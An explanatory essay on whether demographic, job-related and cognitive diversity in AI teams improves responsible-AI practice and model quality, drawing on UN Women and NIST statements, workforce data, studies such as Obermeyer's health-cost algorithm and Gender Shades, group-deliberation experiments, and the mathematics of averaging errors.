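# Does team diversity improve responsible-AI practice and model quality?

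## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), team diversity means differences among the people who build a system, including gender, ethnicity, age, profession and ways of thinking. Many public bodies, companies and researchers hold that diverse teams build fairer and better AI than uniform ones. They propose diversity mainly as a remedy for algorithmic bias, which is systematic error or unequal treatment by a model that disadvantages a group of people. For example, a model that ranks job applicants is biased if it marks women down for career breaks that have no bearing on the job.

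People who recommend diversity as a cure for biased models often don't specify which differences they mean or how those differences would help. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) warned that this vagueness leads to empty or easily refuted claims and to badly designed experiments. They also treated performance and justice as separate questions. They argued that a company that values diversity only for improving performance requires people from marginalised groups, and nobody else, to prove their worth before joining.

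### The claim as its proponents make it

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, made a typical recent version of the claim in *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, published in June 2026. The agency wrote that women make up only 30% of the world's AI workforce, so the people who design AI systems are not representative of the people who use them, and that this "glaring gap is compounding the problem" of gender bias. It cited a study in which 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias, and tests in which language models completed sentences about women or men and about 20% of the completions were sexist or misogynistic.

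UN Women mainly blames training data that reflect decades of unequal representation, and treats the make-up of the workforce as "compounding" the problem. Other statements make stronger claims about the workforce. In New Delhi in February 2026, the agency's regional director, Christine Arab, said that women's underrepresentation in AI development was creating systemic bias, according to The Hitavada's *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* attributes to UN Women the argument that a diverse team has a better chance of spotting bias at the design stage, but the June text has no such sentence. The data specialist Zinnya del Villar made a similar point in an interview, UN Women's *How AI reinforces gender bias* (2025), where she recommended diverse development teams as a way "to avoid blind spots". This was one of five steps she listed, along with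 representative data and more transparent algorithms.

The June text reports that bias is common and that women are a minority of the people who build AI systems. It doesn't compare systems built by mixed teams with systems built by men alone, so both findings could be true but unrelated.

The claim also appears in official documents. Under GOVERN 3.1 of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation's decisions about AI risk should be informed by a team that is diverse in, for example, demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. In the European Union, Article 95 of the AI Act of 2024 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may promote inclusive and diverse development teams, among other things. In the US, however, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed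 NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported. A March 2026 slide deck still listed this among NIST's tasks (NIST, 2026), and in August 2026 NIST's website carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST had not published a replacement by then, so the 2023 text, including GOVERN 3.1, was still current.

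### Three links in a chain

The claim joins three separate links:

1. Who is on the team affects what the team notices.
2. What the team notices affects its responsible-AI practice, which is whatever an organisation does to find and reduce harms from its AI systems. Examples are bias tests, documentation, review and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults).
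3. Practice affects the finished model.

For the model that ranks job applicants, all three links might hold as follows. An engineer who once took a year of parental leave notices a field for months out of work in the input data and asks how the model uses it. The team then writes a test that compares the scores of applicants who are identical except for a career gap. The model fails the test, the engineers drop the field and retrain the model, and the difference in scores shrinks.

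Any of these steps can fail. Someone may raise the question in a meeting, but the team doesn't pursue it because the launch is a week away. The team may run the test, file the result and ship the model unchanged. Or the engineers may drop the field, but the model still infers the same information from the dates of earlier jobs.

A large difference in how often teams notice faults can shrink to a small difference in model quality, because many noticed faults are never successfully repaired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mixed team is 20 percentage points more likely than a uniform one to notice a given fault, that half of the faults a team notices lead to an attempted repair, and that half of those attempts work. The mixed team would then repair the fault only 5 percentage points more often (0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5). A study of a few dozen teams would very likely miss a difference that small.

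So it matters which link a study tests. An experiment in which mixed groups list more risks than uniform groups supports only the first link. A comparison of finished models tests all the links together, but if it finds no difference, it can't show which link failed. Practice can also improve for reasons unrelated to the team's make-up. If a regulator or a large customer demands a bias test, for example, a team of any composition will run it.

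### Which differences, and which results

Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and sexual orientation. Job-related diversity means differences in function, discipline or length of service, so a team of three programmers, a lawyer and a nurse has more of it than a team of five programmers. Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, skills, values or ways of approaching a problem.

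A team can be demographically diverse without being cognitively diverse, and the reverse. Five people from five countries who all took the same machine-learning degree may look at a dataset in much the same way, while two brothers, one a statistician and the other a social worker, may see it differently. Proponents usually want cognitive diversity and recommend demographic diversity as a way to get it. They connect the two through an idea from feminist philosophy of science, the situated nature of knowledge. As Fazelpour and De-Arteaga explain it, people's social situation shapes what they know and which hypotheses they think to pursue. That is plausible for some tasks (the engineer with the career gap is an example) and less so for others, such as choosing how fast a model should learn during training. How strong the connection is for a given task is an empirical question.

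Like "diverse", "better" needs a careful definition. Model quality means how well a model does its task, and researchers measure it by accuracy, by error rates for different groups, or by safety tests. These measures can give different results. Suppose a tenth of a model's users belong to a minority, and the model is right 97% of the time for the majority and 77% of the time for the minority. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its error rate is nearly eight times as high for the minority. A team that closes that gap may barely change the overall accuracy, and it may also finish later. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that diversity can make a group more reliable by delaying its agreement, which is better suited to careful inquiry than to meeting a release schedule.

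### Three concepts of a diverse team

People who agree on the characteristic can still disagree about which team is more diverse. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, building on a classification by Steel and colleagues, describe three concepts of diversity.

Under the *egalitarian* concept, a team is more diverse the more evenly its members are spread across the categories. Its political ideal is equal participation. The performance argument for it is that a group with a wide range of viewpoints is less likely to accept an unjustified assumption without noticing.

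Under the *representative* concept, a team is diverse to the extent that it matches a reference population. Choosing that population involves a value judgment. A company could compare its engineers with the general public, computer science graduates or its own applicants, and get three different answers. The ideal behind this concept is representative democracy, but matching can also help a group judge well. When the evidence on a question is solid, for example, an expert panel with an even mix of opinions would give too many seats to unfounded outlier views.

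Under the *normic* concept, a team is diverse to the extent that it includes people outside the dominant group, especially people whom institutions have historically excluded. This concept is based on social justice and inclusion, and researchers have rarely built measures for it.

For the egalitarian concept a common measure is Blau's index, after the sociologist Peter Blau. Square each category's share of the team, add up the squares and subtract the sum from 1:

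Blau's index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The result is the chance that two random draws from the team, with the first person put back before the second draw, give people from different categories. A team of eight men and two women scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A team of two men and eight women also scores 0.32, because swapping the categories doesn't change the result. A team of five men and five women scores 0.5, the highest possible value with two categories. With four categories the maximum is 0.75, so a gender score based on two categories and an ethnicity score based on four are not on the same scale.

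Fazelpour and De-Arteaga show how far the concepts diverge with an imaginary society in which group A makes up 40% of the population and groups B, C and D make up 20% each. Group A is dominant, and group D has a history of exclusion. The table scores four possible teams. The representative column gives the share of the team that would have to change to match the population, so a lower number in that column means more diversity.

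| Team: shares of A, B, C, D | Egalitarian: Blau's index | Representative: share that would have to change | Normic: share outside group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 15% | 75% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.72 | 0% | 60% |
| 60%, 20%, 20%, 0% | 0.56 | 20% | 40% |
| 0%, 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.56 | 40% | 100% |

Each concept picks a different team as the most diverse. The last two teams tie on Blau's index, although one has nobody from the excluded group and the other has nobody from the dominant one. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that the last team might count as the more representative of those two. On any ordinary measure of distance it is the less representative, as the table shows; the normic concept is the one that favours it.)

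A study can therefore measure one concept of diversity while people cite it as evidence for another. UN Women's complaint that designers are "not representative" of users relies on the representative concept, while a campaign to bring women into all-male teams usually relies on the normic one. A researcher looking for evidence will probably compute Blau's index, which is egalitarian, so a team of eight women and two men would score higher if a man replaced one of the women. People can also cite evidence about one characteristic to support a claim about another. NIST's list in GOVERN 3.1 includes both demographics and disciplines, so a finding that teams with a social scientist write better risk assessments would fit it, but would not be evidence about gender or ethnicity.

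### Who builds AI now

Women are a minority among AI developers on every recent count, though the counts cover different people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, covers authors and inventors, meaning people with AI research, data or models to their name. Across 21 countries in 2025, women made up between 17.5% (Japan) and 32.3% (Saudi Arabia) of this group, with the United States at 27.7%. In almost every country the share had stayed flat since 2010. The data leave out China, a large omission in this field.

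LinkedIn finds similar levels in its members' profiles. Women made up 26% of new US hires into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other occupations, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Women were 18% of new hires with the title "member of technical staff", which is common for research and engineering posts at AI laboratories, but about half of data annotators, who label data or rate a model's outputs for training or testing. Median pay was $223,000 for members of technical staff and $51,000 for annotators. Many women can therefore work on a product while few have a say in its design.

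LinkedIn also studied roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Carrier Management (2026) reported that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies. According to The Persistent, women held 13% of executive AI roles at companies where at least a tenth of all jobs are AI-related.

UN Women's figure of 30% for women's share of the AI workforce is older than it looks. *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026) credits it to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The ILO's figure of about 30% is for 2022, up only four percentage points from 2016, according to eTrade for all. UN Women had already used 30% in June 2024, in *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*, but cited the 2023 *Global Gender Gap Report*. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said women made up 26% of the data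 and AI workforce (United Nations, 2026). The difference between 26% and 30% probably comes from different definitions of AI work, and it changes little for the claim.

Two more important limits are that these figures cover gender but not ethnicity, age or disability, and that they describe countries, companies and occupations rather than teams. If 26% of hires were women and hires joined teams of five at random, about 22% of teams would have no women (0.74⁵). At 18%, about 37% would have none. Real teams do not form at random, so the true shares could be much higher or lower.

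The shortage of women also makes the concepts hard to tell apart in real data. Most AI teams probably have a male majority. On such a team, replacing a man with a woman raises the share of women and, up to an even split, Blau's index. If the more mixed teams in a sample of male-majority teams did better, the cause could be the more even mix or the presence of more women. Only teams with a female majority could help separate the two.

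### What would count as evidence

Suppose a school notices that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks. This is an observational study, because the school compared pupils as they were and didn't assign who ate breakfast. Breakfast may help, but pupils from calm, well-off homes may also be more likely both to eat breakfast and to do their homework, which would produce the link even if breakfast did nothing. The home would then be a confound, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. To rule it out, the school could run a randomised experiment, using a lottery to decide who gets free breakfast. Calm, well-off homes would then be about as common among winners as among losers, so with enough pupils, a clear difference in marks would suggest that breakfast caused it.

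Team diversity is confounded with other factors in the same way. A large, rich company may recruit more widely than a small one and also have the money for a bias-testing group. A company that already cares about fairness may, for that reason, both hire diverse staff and test its models. Surveys such as the consultancy McKinsey's, in which companies with more diverse AI staff report better results, are observational, so they have this problem. Statisticians can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as company size, and a management's attitude to fairness is hard to measure.

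Randomisation has its own limits here. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to mixed or uniform groups, but the members are then usually strangers who work together for an hour or so on a made-up task. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a person's gender or ethnicity. If an experiment gives the same programming job to men and women and compares their code, the women may also differ from the men in training, seniority or employer. The gender comparison is therefore observational, even if the researchers randomised everything else.

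To test the whole causal chain convincingly, researchers would randomly assign several hundred engineers to mixed or uniform teams. Every team would build the same system from the same data to the same deadline. The researchers would then measure each model's accuracy and its error rates for different groups of people, using cases that no team had seen. If they also logged the faults each team raised and the tests it ran, they could see where in the chain a difference between the two kinds of team appeared or disappeared.

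## How could the mix of people on a team change the system it builds?

A team shapes an AI system through its decisions, most of which fall into four stages: choosing the problem, choosing the data and measures, testing, and deciding on release. For the model that ranks job applicants, the team first has to define a good applicant, who could be someone past managers would have hired or someone who went on to do the job well. The team then picks training records and a way to score the model, tests it, and decides whether it is good enough to use.

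Different people often make different decisions about a system. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that US state governments, for example, tend to decide what a model for predicting reoffending should do and then hire outside firms to build it. Even a very diverse team at such a firm can't change a goal it had no part in choosing. The effect of each proposed mechanism therefore depends on the stage at which it could act and on who makes the decisions at that stage.

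### Different lives, different knowledge

The simplest proposal is that people with different backgrounds know different things, so a mixed team misses less. Demographic diversity can help in this way only if a member's background has taught them something relevant that their teammates don't know, the member mentions it, and the task leaves room for using it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect little benefit when one person can easily do the task alone or when it consists of prescribed steps. Differences in knowledge should therefore matter most when a team chooses the problem, the data and the measures, and least when an engineer trains a model towards a fixed target.

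The standard example is a widely used commercial health algorithm that selects patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

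Developers could miss this because a test of how accurately the model predicts cost would find nothing wrong. Suppose two patients have equally severe kidney disease, but one has good insurance and costs $20,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $12,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would have passed conventional validity checks. To find the problem, the team would have had to know that equally ill people get unequal care, realise that this made cost a bad target, and then compare the health of Black and White patients with equal scores.

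A Black patient who had fought for a referral might have known the first of those facts, and so might a nurse or a health economist of any ethnicity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked different knowledge, which is an argument for job-related diversity at least as much as for demographic diversity. All of this is hindsight. Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm and not its makers, so their results don't show that the development team's make-up caused the error or that a more diverse team would have avoided it.

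Developers can also get such knowledge by following a procedure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which uses the health-cost case as an example, includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. A uniform team can do this check too, but a checklist helps only with kinds of error that somebody has already found.

### Standpoint theory

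Standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy, makes the stronger claim that on some subjects marginalised people can have better knowledge, not just different knowledge. Its supporters call this the epistemic advantage thesis. They argue that people who benefit from an institution can easily overlook its flaws, while people it disadvantages can come to understand it more accurately. For example, someone who has spent months appealing against an automated refusal of benefits may know which rules the system misapplies, when a manager who sees only monthly totals does not. The thesis is a reason to include people from excluded groups, but not a reason to aim for an even mix.

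Fazelpour and De-Arteaga explain that standpoint theorists warn against applying the thesis automatically and treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in one context and fail in another. These theorists also distinguish a standpoint from the perspective a person has merely by belonging to a group. Members are more likely to reach the standpoint, but they also have to engage actively with the issue. Without that distinction, the theory would imply that all women, or all Black people, think alike.

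A company that hires one woman and expects her to spot whatever might harm women is therefore contradicting the theory it would probably cite. A Black engineer who has never thought much about access to health care may be no more likely than a White colleague to notice the problem in a table of costs, but a patient advocate may see it at once.

In AI development, the thesis applies mainly to choosing the problem and anticipating harms. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect people with marginalised standpoints to be better at identifying the harm that a choice of training data or metric could cause, if designers' experience affects which failures they foresee. The empirical support they cite for the thesis comes from biomedical and social research, not from studies of AI teams.

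### How mixed groups discuss

Even if nobody's background gives them special knowledge, a mixed group may make better use of what its members know. Psychologists use the term "information elaboration" for sharing, questioning and combining this knowledge. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a group improving software for reading websites. A member with a visual impairment reports a difficulty. A technical expert works out how a redesign could remove it and tells the others, who respond with what they know, and so on. The process breaks down if the first member keeps quiet to avoid offending the software's designer, or if the expert doesn't take the report seriously.

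Steel and colleagues describe two ways in which demographic diversity could help. People who see that their colleagues differ from them expect different opinions, so they prepare more carefully and assume less. People also trust those who resemble them and want to agree with them, so in a uniform group they may accept weak claims and keep their doubts to themselves. Both explanations require that members interact and have some idea of who the others are, and that someone in the group holds a fact or a doubt that the others need. A benefit is therefore most likely in meetings where a team chooses its problem, argues about measures or decides whether to release the system.

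Much of the evidence comes from the management scholar Katherine Phillips and her colleagues. In one experiment, summarised by the Kellogg School of Management (2009), a newcomer joined each group about five minutes after it started work on a problem. Groups were more likely to solve the problem when the newcomer was a social outsider. The outsider also made people uncomfortable, according to BYU News, so a team's impression of how well it works together may be a poor guide to how good its decisions are.

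In *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration* (2013), Loyd, Wang, Phillips and colleagues studied how people prepare for a meeting. In the first experiment, 26 female students read the evidence in a murder case and named a suspect. The researchers told each student that her partner had chosen a different suspect. They also told her, at random, that the partner supported either her own US political party or the other one. Each student then wrote a statement for the partner to read before they met, though there was actually no partner or meeting. Raters scored how thoroughly each student weighed the evidence in her statement, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.13 for students who expected to meet someone from the other party and 3.32 for those who expected to meet someone from their own.

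With only 26 students, the size of that gap means little. A second experiment, with 160 students, found a smaller one and tested a possible cause by changing the instructions:

| Instruction | Partner from other party | Partner from same party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.76 | 3.80 | 0.96 |
| Focus on getting along | 4.09 | 4.24 | −0.15 |
| Focus on the task | 4.78 | 4.39 | 0.39 |

The advantage disappeared when the researchers told everyone to get along. This fits their explanation that people working with someone from another group put less effort into being liked and more into the task. Telling people to focus on the task seemed to help pairs from the same party, though that rise (from 3.80 to 4.39) could be due to chance. If it is real, a manager could get part of the benefit from a uniform team by telling its members to focus on the task. In a third experiment, among pairs who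 disagreed, those from different social categories prepared more and made better decisions. The researchers limited their theory to people who disagree, so it doesn't predict a benefit for a mixed team whose members share a mistaken view.

Sommers (2006) found similar effects with race in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, in which mock juries deliberated on the trial of a Black defendant. Mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information than all-White ones. Black jurors accounted for only part of this difference, since White jurors on mixed juries also cited more facts and made fewer errors than White jurors on all-White ones.

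Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*, randomly assigned White participants to all-White or racially diverse groups of four. The other three members worked for the researchers and routinely backed clearly inferior college applicants. Participants went along with them about 30% of the time in all-White groups and 20% in diverse ones, according to an article in Entrepreneur. The researchers had set up the majority to be wrong, and the more independent participants would have made more mistakes if it had been right. The article includes a warning against taking the results as evidence that diversity improves decision-making in general.

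In a market experiment that Steel and colleagues discuss, Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in Southeast Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or uniform markets. *Hidden figures* reports that prices in the mixed markets fitted true values 58% better. In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma objected that every uniform market consisted of people from the locally dominant ethnicity. Without a uniform market of minority traders, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a mix from the effect of having minority traders. But Levine and colleagues did measure individual pricing skill beforehand, and differences in skill did not explain the result.

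These findings are consistent across puzzles, juries and markets, and both Loyd's and Gaither's teams reproduced their own first results. But Steel and colleagues, who take the theory seriously, wrote in 2019 that it rests on a relatively small part of diversity research and that it was unclear how well the results would replicate. A computer simulation by Fazelpour and Steel shows that diversity can counter conformity in certain circumstances, even when social groups don't differ in what they know. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent but doesn't establish that real teams behave this way. It's also not known whether colleagues who have shared an office for two years still prepare more carefully for each other, as strangers in a laboratory do.

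### What people care about

Two people may both know that a model makes more errors for older applicants but disagree about whether to delay the launch, because they have different priorities. If such priorities differ between demographic groups, the mix of people on a team could affect which problem it chooses to work on and when it is willing to release a system. This requires that people act on their priorities at work and have enough power to influence the team's decisions.

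*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid online tasks such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated how important seven of them were for particular systems, and chose between conflicting values. Practitioners rated most values as less important than the general public did, but they put fairness among their top five more often.

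Women rated all seven values higher than men did, and Black respondents rated four of them, including fairness, higher than White respondents did. The differences were small. For a bank's loan system, the predicted fairness rating from a White man in the public sample was about 0.81. Being a woman added 0.05, and being Black added 0.08. Switching to a system that recommends films lowered the rating by 0.18, so the kind of system affected it more than the respondent's gender or race did.

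Women and Black respondents also gave higher ratings to performance, one of the seven values, so their ratings don't show which values they would give up for others. When respondents had to choose between fairness and performance, women, Black respondents and people who had experienced discrimination each showed no significant difference from other respondents. Politics did predict the choice, with liberals 15.5% more likely to put fairness first. Familiarity with user research also went with higher ratings for most values, which again suggests that job-related diversity could matter.

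Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the low shares of women and Black people among practitioners explain about 15% of the gap in ratings between practitioners and the public. They suggest that hiring more women and Black people may bring these values more attention. That is possible, but the survey measured only practitioners' opinions, not what they do at work. Most of the practitioners (156 of 175) had answered an open call on Twitter and may care more about AI ethics than their colleagues do. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) notes that a survey of this kind gives little insight into how people reason through a dilemma.

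In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) used medical patents to see what inventors worked on. Research areas with a 10 percentage point higher share of female inventors had a 1.2 percentage point higher share of patents focused on women's needs, after adjusting for disease, technology and changes over time. The link held only for teams led by women, and more women in supporting roles made no difference. The study didn't cover AI, but its finding about leadership matters there because women are far more common among data annotators than among researchers and engineers.

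The same researchers later analysed more than 430,000 US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010, according to IESE Insight. Koning wrote for HealthyWomen that women's inventions were 35% more likely than men's to benefit women's health. The closest parallel in these data to a bias test is testing whether an invention affects men and women differently, which female inventors were also more likely to do, according to McGill University's *Patently harmful*.

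These results are observational. A woman who wants to work on women's health may seek out a laboratory that allows it, and she may have different interests from a woman who joins a project with a fixed goal. The patents are good evidence that inventors' gender is linked to the problems they choose, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company added a woman to an existing product team.

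### Faults found by the people they affect

People may also discover a fault, during testing or after release, because the product fails for them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the usual example. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru compiled a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African and three European countries.

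Microsoft's service had the lowest overall error rate, 6.3%, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The other two services misclassified 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The pattern was much the same in the South African portraits alone, where picture quality was more even.

Both authors are Black women, which plausibly helped them think of the test, but they give a technical reason for looking at skin type: default camera settings suit lighter skin. One case can't show whether other researchers would have done the same. The authors also tested existing products, so the case doesn't show a diverse team building a better one. Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru at Microsoft Research. Microsoft made one of the products, but they tested the services as offered to the public, without knowing what data had trained them.

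People who find faults don't have to be on the development team. They can be outside researchers, paid testers or customers, and once a balanced set of photographs exists, any team can use it. But this only works if the people affected can see the fault. A woman can see that a program is wrong when it labels her as male, but a patient who never hears about an extra-help programme can't tell that an algorithm ranked her too low. Relying on affected people to notice the health-cost error would therefore probably have failed.

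### How differences can hurt a team

Diversity can also make a team worse. People sort each other into "us" and "them" by visible traits, which psychologists call social categorisation, and they tend to trust and listen to "them" less. Many researchers describe diversity as a double-edged sword because a mixed team may know more but communicate less. In an AI team, a tester who doubts that anyone will listen may never report an odd result, so the team can't use it to improve the model.

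*Racial Attention Deficit* documents one such failure. White Americans rated Black peers as less competent than White ones and were less likely to follow their example, even when doing so would have improved their own decisions. This complicates the theory of information elaboration. Putting less trust in people unlike themselves may keep traders from copying a bad price, but it may also lead engineers to ignore a correct warning. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits of diversity may depend on unjust behaviour such as stereotyping.

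The damage may be greater when several differences split a team into the same groups. Researchers call such a division a faultline, and Steel and colleagues give the example of a group of white male doctors and Black female nurses. Ordinary diversity scores can miss faultlines. A team of two male engineers and two female lawyers scores 0.5 on Blau's index for both gender and profession, and so does a team with a man and a woman from each profession. But in the first team, a disagreement about whether to delay a release can easily set men against women as well as engineers against lawyers. In the second, each member shares either gender or profession with two of the other three.

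### What decides which effect wins

Researchers have proposed many conditions under which the benefits of diversity should outweigh the costs, including that the task is complex and leaves room for judgment. Steel and colleagues add that a balanced group may do better than one with a lone outsider, and that distrust may fade as people work together. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect more benefit where power relations are fairly equal, members are open to social differences, and leaders actively support people from marginalised groups. They warn that without such support, bringing in people from these groups and expecting better results may set them up to fail.

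The philosopher Helen Longino proposed conditions for objective science that apply easily to an AI team. A community needs recognised places to raise criticism, shared standards to judge it by, a duty to respond, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. In practice, anyone on the team could file a concern about a model before release, the team could agree in advance how large a gap in error rates is acceptable, and the product manager could be required to answer concerns in writing. The same rules would probably help a uniform team too.

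With this many conditions, supporters can explain almost any result after the fact. If a diverse team does badly, they can say that one of the conditions was missing. Average effects across many studies of teams are mixed, which could mean that context matters or that diversity makes little difference. To tell these apart, researchers have to predict which difference among team members should help, at which stage and under what conditions, and then test the prediction.

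## When do different people's errors cancel out?

Mathematically, averaging team members' estimates of a number improves accuracy only to the extent that the members make different errors. The estimates could be forecasts of how often a model will fail, ratings of how harmful an answer is, or the outputs of models that several engineers trained separately.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page has made much of an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. As Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states it, the error of a crowd equals the average error of its members minus the diversity of their predictions. With squared errors, this is:

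(p̄ − t)² = average of (pᵢ − t)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here t is the true value, pᵢ is one member's prediction and p̄ is the average prediction. The last term is the variance of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are.

Suppose a model will fail 100 times next month, and two engineers predict 90 and 106 failures. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The average prediction is 98, and each engineer's prediction is 8 away from it, so the spread is 8² = 64. The theorem gives 68 − 64 = 4, which matches the squared error of 98. If the first engineer had predicted 110 instead of 90, each engineer would have been as accurate as before, but both predictions would have been too high. The spread would then be 4, and the squared error of the average would be 68 − 4 = 64.

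The proof splits each member's error into two parts, the difference between the prediction and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the spread plus the crowd's squared error. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from the average add up to zero.

Page's example uses seven experts' forecasts of the first dozen picks in the 2005 NFL draft. The experts' errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Subtracting the spread of their forecasts, 102.9, gives the crowd's error of 34.4, which was lower than any expert's. A crowd's error can't exceed the average error of its members, but Page notes that the crowd doesn't always beat its best member.

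Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. The equation is always true, but it doesn't imply that a team should look for people who disagree, because someone with an unusual prediction usually raises both the spread and the average error. If the engineer who predicted 90 had predicted 74, the spread would have risen from 64 to 256. But the average squared error would have risen from 68 to 356, and the crowd's squared error from 4 to 100.

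### Scatter and shared bias

A team rarely knows in advance who will guess too high, so it has to think about errors over many cases. Suppose two people both have a bias of b, meaning that their predictions are too high by b on average. Around that bias, each person's errors scatter with variance s². The correlation r describes how far the two people's scatter moves together: it is 1 if they always miss in the same direction by the same amount and 0 if their misses are unrelated. The average of their predictions then has a mean squared error of:

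b² + s²(1 + r)/2

The first term appears because both people have the same bias, so their average has it too. The second term is the variance of the averaged scatter, (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4.

One person alone has a mean squared error of b² + s². If r = 0.8, adding the second person reduces the scatter term only to 0.9s². If r = 0.2, it falls to 0.6s². For a team of n people the scatter term is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which gives these values as multiples of s²:

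| Correlation of errors | One person | Two people | Ten people | Very large team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.8 |

If each person is equally accurate and equally biased, two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are together more accurate than a team of any size whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Averaging does not remove the shared bias. If b = 10, s² = 100 and r = 0.2, one person has a mean squared error of 200, a pair 160 and a very large team 120, of which 100 is bias. Shared training data can produce this kind of error. If two engineers both use the cost of care as a proxy for illness, as the makers of the health-care algorithm did, both models and their average will share that algorithm's racial bias. The engineers need a different target or better data to fix this, because a third model trained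 in the same way would have the same bias.

Disagreement within the team doesn't reveal the bias either. The expected spread of the pair's predictions is s²(1 − r)/2, which doesn't contain b. Two people can disagree on every case and still share a large error, which they will find only by comparing their predictions with something outside the team.

When members' estimates are averaged, the bias of the result is the average of their biases. If one person's estimate is 10 too high and another's is 6 too low, their average is 2 too high. If the second estimate is 6 too high instead, the average is 8 too high, which is better than the first person's estimate but worse than the second's.

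Similar arithmetic applies to finding faults. If two testers each miss 30% of a model's faults and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.8, together they will miss about 26%, so the second tester adds very little.

### When a less accurate member helps

A newcomer who is less accurate than everyone on a team can still make the team's average estimate more accurate. Suppose two people make unbiased estimates with unrelated errors. If their error variances are s₁² and s₂², the average of their estimates has an error variance of (s₁² + s₂²)/4, which is lower than the first person's whenever s₂² is less than three times s₁². For example, if the first person's variance is 100, averaging with someone whose variance is 250 reduces the error variance to 87.5, but averaging with someone whose variance is 400 increases it to 125.

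Correlated errors make it much harder for a second person to help. If r = 0.8, the variance of the second person's errors must be below about 1.2 times the first's, so someone who makes the same kinds of errors as the team has to be nearly as accurate as the team to improve the result.

The team could also give the weaker member less weight. If the two members' variances are 100 and 400 and their errors are unrelated, weights of 80% and 20% give the pair a variance of 80. But choosing good weights requires knowing how accurate each person is. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) notes that simple averages forecast surprisingly well in practice, even though they are not optimal in general.

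### The Hong–Page theorem

Team members often build on each other's work instead of averaging their answers. For example, one engineer improves a model until she runs out of ideas, and then a colleague with different ideas takes over. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this process and summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, which is a form of cognitive diversity.

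In their theorem, each solver starts from some solution and moves to others until stuck, never accepting a worse one. A team stops only when all its members are stuck at the same solution. The theorem also makes three main assumptions:

1. The problem is difficult, so no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
2. The solvers are diverse: for every solution except the best, at least one solver will move on from it.
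3. One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from a pool, where the same solver can be drawn many times. They prove that for some team size and some larger number of draws, a random team will beat a team of the best performers among those draws. A large enough random team always finds the best solution because, whatever the sticking point, at least one member can get past it. But the best performers in a large enough draw are all copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

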